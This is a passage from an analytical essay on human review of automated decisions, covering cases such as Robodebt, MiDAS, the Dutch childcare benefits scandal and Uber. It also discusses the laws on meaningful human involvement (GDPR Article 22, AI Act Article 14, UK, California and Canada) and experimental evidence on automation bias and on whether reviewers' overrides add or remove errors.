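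The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and managers told officers to direct recipients to the website. Only about 40% of recipients in the pilots had made contact, so the department could have foreseen that averaging would settle most cases. After the launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had previously examined in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

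Staff were therefore mostly absent from the process, and the department overruled employees who objected. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, recounts that the compliance officer Colleen Taylor complained in early 2016 that her superiors wanted staff to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later she wrote to the head of the department, also without success. Putting staff back into the process would not have been enough. The manual version the department ran in 2015 also relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond, so an officer who followed that rule would have made the same mistake as the software.

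The Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A further settlement brought repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

Newspapers and social media had exposed obviously wrong debts by December 2016, within three months of the full launch, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the scheme's debts were accurate given the available information, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those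 individual cases but kept averaging. Because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, other recipients were unlikely to learn of them. The government did not stop using averages as the sole proof of a debt until November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised that the practice could not support a debt.

The older process is a reasonable example of data matching that worked acceptably. It used the same tax records as Robodebt, but an officer had to look for evidence before the department demanded money. The Commission thought the officers had probably already found most of the money owed for those years, which would help explain why Robodebt never came close to its savings target. The judgement that the older process worked acceptably rests on its design and the money recovered, not on a measured error rate for the officers.

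### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia by using software to accuse people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, opened to claimants in October 2013. According to allegations summarised in 2018 by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system spread a person's quarterly income evenly across every week, even if the person had truthfully reported no income in some of them. If the result did not match the claim, MiDAS flagged the file and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten days to reply. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. Certain answers produced a finding of fraud. Failing to return the form also produced one, as a federal appeals court explained in its 2023 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*.

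No official had to agree with the finding before the notice went out. The claimant had 30 days to protest, and could then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. If nobody protested, the finding became final, and the state could later seize tax refunds or garnish wages. People were thus involved only in the appeals, which many claimants had little chance of reaching. The four plaintiffs in *Cahoo* had all stopped receiving benefits before MiDAS flagged them. The district court also found that the questionnaires did not tell claimants specifically what they had allegedly done wrong.

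Estimates of the error rate differ widely because they cover different groups of cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that a state review of some of them found 93% to be wrong. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. That figure may overstate the error rate, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that a later review of about 28,000 cases had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed so far that year. None of these rates can be applied to all 53,633 cases, but even 20,000 false accusations would be more than a third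 of them.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after problems emerged. The US Department of Labor and Michigan's auditor general later criticised the system's logic and its vague notices. In *Cahoo*, the appeals court nevertheless granted two supervisors immunity, because no earlier case had clearly established that forms and appeal steps like these were unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

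### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, used what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model to score their applications for the risk of inaccuracy. When the model flagged someone as a fraud risk, a civil servant had to check the case by hand but received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* explains that parents who asked what they had done wrong got no answer, partly because the civil servants did not know either. EDRi also points out that the manual check weakened the parents' position in one respect, because European data protection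 law gives people a right to learn the logic of a fully automated decision, and this system was only partly automated.

DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that one of the model's categories was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The model also adjusted itself based on experience, which Amnesty says created a discriminatory loop. Such a loop can form unintentionally. If reviewers examine more foreign applicants, they will find more of those applicants' mistakes, and a model that learns from the findings will then rate foreign applicants as even riskier. The data protection regulator concluded that the tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), the authority still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator later fined the authority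 €2.75 million.

The reviewers acted on scores they could not explain. To disagree, a reviewer had to show that a file contained nothing wrong without knowing why the model had flagged it. But the software only selected files for review, while officials stopped the payments and demanded a full year's allowance back over small errors. For years the courts upheld this strict reading of the law. A more accurate model would have spared some families an investigation, but it would not have changed those penalties.

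The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. Their lawyers, the national ombudsman and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL exposed the cases over several years. A parliamentary inquiry then found that officials had withheld information from parliament, and the government resigned in January 2021.

### Reading override rates and review times

Agencies seldom publish what their reviewers did in each case, so outsiders often rely on the override rate, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change. This rate is often very low. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the assigned group, and did so for about 0.6% of profiles. Prisons in Catalonia use the RisCanvi tool to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The newspaper *La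 Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff departed from the tool's rating in 3.2% of cases.

These figures look like rubber-stamping, but they are also what an accurate tool would produce. If reviewers never spoil a correct output, the override rate is the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers recognise. At the benefits office, reviewers who examined every claim would override 5% × 60%, or 3%, which is close to the Catalan figure. An override rate of 0.6% fits very different offices:

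| Software's error rate | Share of errors recognised | Override rate | Errors left in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 0.6% | 400 |
| 5% | 12% | 0.6% | 4,400 |
| 20% | 3% | 0.6% | 19,400 |

In the top row, the reviewers are as good as those at the benefits office and the software is five times more accurate. In the bottom row, the reviewers miss nearly all the errors. Telling these two situations apart requires an independent measure of how often the software is wrong, for instance by having officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing its output. Controlled tests of reviewers similarly use cases whose right answers the researchers already know.

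Even that would not fully settle the Polish case, because a profile is partly a judgement about how much help someone needs, and no later event proves that judgement right or wrong. The RisCanvi figure has a different weakness, which is that staff can change the result without it counting as an override. They supply the answers from which the tool calculates its rating, so a staff member who expects a bad rating can soften an answer.

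Review times can show whether a person considered each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether a patient's diagnosis was on a list of those that justified a given test or procedure. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, so the doctors cannot have exercised judgement on most of these claims, whether or not the list was accurate.

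Cigna replied that PxDx sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care, since patients had already been treated. If the list was sound, most of the denials may have been correct under the policy. But the denials then came from the list, and doctors signed them without doing the medical review that a signature implies.

Sometimes reviewers follow the software because they fear being punished for disagreeing. A federal court's *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025) summarises a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that the insurer Humana allegedly uses in deciding whether to stop paying for patients' care. The plaintiffs allege that Humana disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the tool's predictions, and that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. If the first allegation is true, a low override rate at Humana would reflect employees' fear more than the tool's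 accuracy. The reversal rate would be strong evidence against the tool if most patients appealed, but it may be a poor guide to denials that patients never contested.

A high rate of disagreement between investigators and an algorithm doesn't prove that the review is good either. In Denmark, 90% of the cases opened by a benefits algorithm called Model Abroad turned out not to involve fraud, according to an Amnesty report covered by Fortune (2024). Investigators evidently did not accept every flag. Whether 90% is a bad result depends on how common this fraud is. If 1% of all recipients commit it, a tool whose flags are right 10% of the time does ten times better than picking names at random. Nine out of ten people it flags are still investigated despite not having committed fraud. Amnesty objects that the model selects people partly by nationality.

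### New systems in 2026

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has begun to use AI to screen some treatments before paying for them, under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which started in six states in January 2026. Technology companies examine requests for a short list of services, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy, and earn a share of the spending they prevent. Medicare's administrators have promised that licensed clinicians, not software, will make every decision to refuse a request.

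In Baum and Laux's terms, the clinician is a gate for refusals, which is sensible because a wrongful refusal can delay treatment, while a wrongful approval mainly costs money. But PxDx also had a doctor sign every denial, so the promise does not guarantee that anyone will read the file. Data on how long clinicians spend on each refusal, and how many of the software's proposed refusals they change to approvals, would help show how closely they review the cases. The companies earn more when Medicare spends less, so the clinicians they employ may also face pressure to agree with refusals.

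On 21 May 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced the Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight initiative (AERO), which uses AI to re-score at least five years of the annual audits required from organisations that spend $1 million or more a year in federal funds. The department can respond to problems by withholding payments, ending grants or barring an organisation from future funding. Hundreds of grantees have failed to submit audits, some by more than two years, and software can detect a missing audit with little risk of error. Re-scoring submitted audits involves more judgement, and according to The National Law Review the department has not publicly explained how the tool does it.

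The role of people is also less clear in AERO than in WISeR. The National Law Review's article on how hospitals could fight the initiative in court describes AI tools doing work that human auditors might have done. It accepts that an AI flag may prompt an investigation, but argues that the department must give its own reasons for any penalty. AERO will resemble Australia's data matching before Robodebt if an official responds to a flag by asking the hospital for its records and then decides, but it will resemble Robodebt if the flag leads to a penalty unless the hospital disproves it.

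Australia has introduced a tool that its own assessors cannot overrule. Since November 2025, human assessors have interviewed people who apply for aged care, but the Integrated Assessment Tool uses the answers to set their level of support. Some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened got a lower level than before. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the health department has received 834 requests for internal review.

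The Senate has passed a bill that would make the tool support assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews reported on it. A separate government bill on disability insurance would extend automation by allowing computers to make decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement.

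## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Much of the world has laws that resemble Medicare's promise that a clinician will make every refusal. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on the part people should play when governments use algorithms. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions, which software makes on its own. Many of these follow the EU's data protection regulation. Another fourteen emphasise human discretion, meaning that an official must remain free to depart from the software's output. The other seven, including a Washington State law on facial recognition, call for "meaningful" human input, because an official can be present and free to disagree without checking anything.

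None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely. Green finds three elements in them: the reviewer can overrule the software, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. His counts do not measure how popular each approach is, since ten of the fourteen documents on discretion concern American risk-assessment tools that he included because they were controversial.

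### Two charges against the requirement

Green argues that these policies assume people can tell good software advice from bad, an ability they mostly lack. Most of the research he reviews found that people follow wrong advice and often reject good advice, so a right to override the software does not reliably improve decisions.

Green also argues that requiring human review causes harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges consult the score as long as they used their discretion, and required that a list of known concerns accompany it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this ruling. There is no reason to show a judge a score that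 may not change the sentence, but if it may, the court's worries about errors and due process remain. The contradiction is less complete than he suggests, since a score could prompt a judge to look again at part of the file without settling the sentence. But the court had no evidence that judges use scores in this limited way.

A reviewer can also take the blame for other people's choices. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies had chosen to use it, while the investigators had little say.

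In these cases officials used the reviewer as a defence, but we don't know whether they would have rejected the software if no reviewer had been available, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that some legal protections cover only decisions made without human involvement, which gives organisations an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" and say no more about it. The Dutch parents lost a right to an explanation under such a rule, because a civil servant had checked their files.

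### Article 22, step by step

The protection those parents did not get depends on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Suppose the benefits office is in an EU country and refuses the hotel cleaner's claim.

Article 22 applies only if the refusal is a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the cleaner, as losing a benefit clearly is, and was "based solely on automated processing". If an official genuinely decided the claim, it does not apply, and she has to rely on other law. European regulators have said since 2018 that the official's involvement must be more than "a token gesture" to count.

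If the software did decide alone, the refusal is unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

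A human reviewer can therefore be involved before the decision, which takes it outside Article 22, or afterwards, as a safeguard. Green objects that later review helps only people who know about it and have the means to request it, and that the decision may already have harmed them. As the earlier figures for the benefits office showed, few wrong refusals may reach an appeal.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The original wording was still in force in August 2026, when the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* discussed a large fine under it.

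### When the score is the decision

An organisation may have a person sign each decision even when an outside score effectively determines the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and supplies the score to lenders. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency described its method only in outline and argued that the bank had made the decision.

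The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in making, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise applicants would be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have to explain one, since it had made no decision. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

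The ruling focuses on the score's influence rather than on who signs. A bank employee who must sign every refusal is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the score may still legally count as the decision. Baum and Laux treat the legal meaning of "decision" as a separate question that their causal categories cannot settle.

If the benefits office bought its scores from a vendor and its reviewers refused nearly everyone who scored below 0.7, the vendor's score could itself count as the decision. Both organisations would then have to consider whether an exception covered it. The Court of Justice did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. Its ruling also concerned a score that one organisation supplied to another, so it is less certain how far the reasoning extends to a recommendation that an office produces for its own staff.

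### Symbolic review at Uber

Dutch courts have looked more closely at what reviewers do. Uber's software flagged several drivers for suspected fraud, and the company deactivated their accounts. The drivers argued that software alone had made these decisions. Uber replied that a specialised team had investigated each case. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that two members of that team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, and that the Amsterdam District Court, in the first ruling, accepted this as meaningful human involvement. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that written protocols required the team to consider facts beyond the software's signal.

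In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's defence and found that the company had infringed Article 22 in the cases of three drivers, even though its review process was stronger on paper than most agencies'. According to Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers in London, the court held that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* identifies three shortcomings: the team worked in Kraków, nobody had heard the drivers' side, and the court had no example of the team contacting a suspended driver before deciding what to do.

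The two courts disagreed mainly about proof. The first accepted Uber's description of its procedure, while the appeal court expected evidence that the procedure had made a difference. An employer that loses on this point may have had diligent reviewers who kept poor records, but a worker has no access to those records and could hardly prove that the reviewers were not diligent.

In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, drivers asked for their fraud probability scores, their earnings profiles and information on how the app allocated journeys. The appeal court again said that oversight must be more than a token act. WageIndicator reports that the court ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge its decisions.

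In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over other deactivations, following a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. This case was easier than the appeal court's because the authority did not have to judge the quality of a review. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and plans to appeal. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

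### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR applies to the organisation that makes the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also places duties on the company that supplies the software. It classifies certain systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to determine who is eligible for benefits. Under Article 14, the supplier must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

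The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Article 14 explicitly requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. A separate provision requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

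Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, and doing so improves on laws that rely on a person's mere presence to catch errors. But awareness of the bias is a weak remedy. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people received training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires a different kind of human involvement from Article 22. Lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring a person to be involved in each decision before it goes out, whereas Article 14 requires someone outside the process who can correct it. An office could therefore comply with one and breach the other. A well-trained monitor who watches the benefits software and stops it when something looks wrong may provide effective oversight under Article 14. But most refusals would still go out without anyone's involvement, and Article 22 would prohibit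 them unless an exception applied.

The AI Act is also harder to avoid by having a person sign off on decisions. According to the National Law Review article, a system for recruitment or performance evaluation may be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

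### The United Kingdom changes the default

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This puts into statute a test that the EU has left to regulators and courts. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires considering how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

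The consequences of failing the test are milder in the UK than in the EU. On 5 February 2026, the UK moved from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A British benefits office may let software decide ordinary claims alone if the office informs claimants, lets them make representations and contest the result, and gives them access to human intervention. Disability claims involve health data, so the office needs either explicit consent or a legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

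The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the test in more detail in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this draft guidance, a reviewer should examine the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer should also take the relevant data into account and be trained to understand the system's logic and limitations. These criteria apply to every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the software or entering the data does not count as review.

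The draft rejects spot checks. If the benefits office reads a random tenth of its claims, the other 90,000 decisions are still solely automated. The ICO gives the example of an HR manager who reviews a clocking-in system's data before warning an employee about lateness. The manager is meaningfully involved because they decide whether to issue the warning.

A less noticed exclusion in the draft may be broad. Software that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a list of accepted payment cards, does not count as making a decision of its own. An agency with a scheme like Robodebt could argue that averaging a person's income is such a rule. That argument should fail, because tax liabilities and penalties also count as significant decisions under the draft, but the guidance would be safer if it addressed the case directly.

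The guidance is not final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported in August 2026 that the final version was due that summer. It also reported that a code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, was not expected to take effect before 2027. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

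The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had an "approve" button, even if the officer never read a file.

### California and Canada

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education or health care. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside the rules, a business needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the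 business must notify people beforehand and usually let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

This is more demanding than a right to override, because the second condition requires the reviewer to do some analysis. But the rules cover private companies, so a California benefits agency would not have to follow them. A state law of September 2026 deals with employers that fire people on the basis of AI alone. Like Article 22, it raises the question of how much a manager must do before a decision no longer counts as based on AI alone.

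Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal agencies, takes the opposite approach to coverage. It sorts systems by the impact of their decisions. Software may make low-impact decisions by itself. For decisions with "high" or "very high" impact, the 2021 text that Green quotes requires "specific human intervention points" and a human final decision. The government has since revised the directive but kept the division by impact. This requires human involvement where mistakes do the most harm, but an official can formally make the final decision by accepting whatever the software recommends.

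### Where German law needs no reviewer

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision if a specific law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for evaluative judgement. Because national law authorises these decisions, they can fall within an exception to Article 22. The proposed Australian law on disability insurance would go further by allowing computers to exercise the kind of judgement that section 35a reserves for people.

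Separate provisions cover taxes and social benefits. A benefits authority may automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It must also consider relevant facts the claimant reports that the automated process would miss. If the hotel cleaner wrote that she had gone two months without shifts, the authority could not ignore this just because its form had no box for it. This safeguard works only if a person or another program reads what she wrote.

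The German tax code has a more developed system. Software selects risky returns for officials to examine, but it must also send them a sufficient random sample. Officials may pick out further cases themselves, and the tax authority must regularly check whether the selection system achieves its purpose. The law thus does without a human reviewer in most cases, but the random sample can reveal errors in returns that the software classified as safe.

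### Four minutes per file

Suppose the benefits office assigns a reviewer to every claim, allows four minutes for each, and gives the reviewer formal power to override. At that pace, 100,000 claims take about 6,700 hours, a year's work for roughly four full-time reviewers. At 20 minutes per claim, the office would need about 21. Given the difference in cost, a director would want to know whether the law requires the longer review.

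| Rule | What it mainly examines | Result for the four-minute reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | Presence | Passes |
| UK test for the intelligence services | Presence | Would pass |
| Canadian directive, high-impact decisions | Presence and final authority | Passes on its wording |
| AI Act Article 14 | Authority and the means to use it | Uncertain, as it sets no minimum time |
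| ICO draft guidance | Authority and actual consideration | May pass on simple claims, probably fails on complex ones |
| Californian rules, if they covered the office | Authority and actual analysis | As under the ICO draft |
| Amsterdam appeal court | Evidence of actual review | Fails unless records show real investigation |
| *SCHUFA* | The score's influence | May not matter, if reviewers nearly always follow a score |
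| German law on social benefits | Whether the case needs an official | May not need a reviewer at all |

In four minutes, a reviewer may be able to confirm that a claimant's address matches the register, but cannot read a medical history, or telephone a hotel and find out that two employers are really one. The ICO and Californian tests can take account of this because they require the reviewer to consider relevant information. A regulator would still have to find out what the reviewer did in those four minutes, and would learn very little about that from the reviewer's formal power to override.

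None of these tests measures how many errors the reviewer catches. Two offices could have the same software, training, records and four-minute limit. In one, reviewers recognise 60% of the 5,000 errors and correct 3,000. In the other, the files are harder to read, so reviewers recognise 30% and correct 1,500. The second office sends out 1,500 more wrong decisions, but both have the same legal position under every test in the table. Article 14 comes closest to distinguishing them because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no error rate for judging this.

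The override rate would be a poor alternative for regulators, because an office could raise it without making better decisions. Green notes that several guidance documents already treat a reviewer who agrees with the software too often as a sign that the decision is solely automated. An office could satisfy such a test by keeping poor software, which gives reviewers plenty to correct, or by encouraging them to change decisions that were right. If it improved the software instead, claimants would receive fewer wrong decisions, but the office would look less compliant because reviewers would have fewer errors to override.

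## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Researchers have measured how many of a machine's errors human reviewers correct and how many correct decisions they wrongly overturn, neither of which the legal tests cover. Much of the evidence supports Green's doubts about human review, but some reviewers do catch errors, and the studies suggest possible reasons.

Automation bias can lead reviewers to make errors of commission and omission. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a reviewer at the benefits office might refuse the hotel cleaner's claim because the software recommended refusal, even though her file contained a letter from the hotel. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer might pay a claim with an obvious mistake because no warning appeared on the screen.

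Reviewers can also reject good advice. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes "algorithmic aversion", in which people stop trusting a system because it has been wrong before. Others reject advice because they believe they know better. Training staff to be more sceptical may lead them to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

### Students and pilots with a faulty aid

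The best-known experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each completed eight short flights with 100 events in total, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and had to press the right button for each event. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the gauges were always right but the aid could make mistakes. The aid failed 12 times, six times by giving no prompt during an event and six times by recommending a response that the gauges contradicted.

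Students using a computer aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 3%, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's false prompts. On average, they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

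Professional pilots did no better in a related test. During a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators, but Aviation Today reports that nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

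In the 1999 article, the students with the aid gave more correct responses over all 100 events than those without it, averaging 88.7 to 83.7, although the abstract reports that the unaided students outperformed them. The unaided students did better only on the 12 events on which the aid failed, averaging about 11.8 correct responses to the aided students' 5.6. On the other 88 events, the aided students averaged 83 correct responses and the unaided students 72. If the aided students had relied on the aid just as heavily, they would have lost their overall advantage once it failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%.

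The experiment therefore shows that people can become worse at catching a machine's errors and still make fewer errors overall. The students could check the machine by glancing at gauges that were always right, whereas an office reviewer who doubts a recommendation may have to make telephone calls and may still not find out the truth. People who overlook perfect evidence in plain view will probably also overlook evidence that takes effort to find. But students completing a course requirement may also care less about a missed gauge than an official does about a family's income.

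The term "automation bias" may misleadingly suggest a failing in the person. Alberdi argues that calling these errors "over-reliance" can hide their causes and lead to ineffective remedies, especially for systems that raise alerts. If an aid raises an alert for 94% of events, the absence of an alert is a fairly good sign that nothing is wrong. A reviewer with 40 files to read can sensibly spend more time on the flagged ones. The reviewer will then miss some errors in the others, and being told to trust the software less does not give them time to read every file.

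### When review adds more errors than it removes

The earlier calculations for the benefits office assumed that reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation, but most real reviewers sometimes do. If the software gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, a reviewer who examines all 1,000 and corrects 60% of the errors leaves 20. If the reviewer also overturns 5% of the 950 correct recommendations, that adds an average of 47.5 errors. The office then has 67.5 errors, compared with 50 if the software had decided alone. Over a year of 100,000 claims, review would increase the number of errors from 5,000 to 6,750.

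Review breaks even if the reviewer corrects 30 errors and overturns 30 of the 950 correct recommendations, or about 3.2% of them. More generally, let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overturns. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, so review reduces errors only if *f* is below *ce*/(1 − *e*).

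This limit becomes stricter as the software improves. The table shows this for a reviewer who always corrects 60% of the software's errors and overturns 2% of its correct recommendations.

| Software's error rate | Break-even rate of wrong overrides | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 200 | 96 |
| 5% | 3.2% | 50 | 39 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 10 | 23.8 |

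This reviewer halves the number of errors when the software is poor but, though just as careful, more than doubles it when the software is very good. An office that upgrades its software without changing its review procedure can therefore end up with a review that introduces more errors than it corrects.

When a decision has only two possible outcomes, review helps if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the first example, 30 of the 77.5 overrides were right, or 39%. The override rate alone would not show this. The calculation counts every error equally, so it would change if the office considered a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment. A reviewer who overturned only refusals might then do more good than harm even if fewer than half of the overrides were right.

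*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between detecting errors and achieving synergy. Synergy requires a reviewer to step in when the output is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, reliably enough that the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. The reviewer who left 67.5 errors was fairly good at detection but did not achieve synergy. The paper cites work by Vaccaro and others (2024) as evidence that overseers can miss wrong outputs or intervene ineffectively, and experiments by Green and Chen (2019) as evidence that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases of its own.

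### Judges who overrule a risk score

Some of the best evidence on how people override algorithms in practice comes from studies of American bail hearings. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. In many places, the judge sees a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The tools in these studies are simple formulas that add up points for age, criminal record and similar facts.

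RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* cites studies in which bail judges frequently ignored risk assessment tools, but the tools' recommendations still have some influence. Albright, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that recommendations changed decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same, so the judges were responding to more than information about risk. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can share the blame for it.

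It is harder to tell whether the overrides were good. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

A judge may override a tool because she favors a policy of releasing more people than it recommends, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 miss court or are arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her choices led to two more cases of misconduct than the algorithm's would have, with the same number of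 people released.

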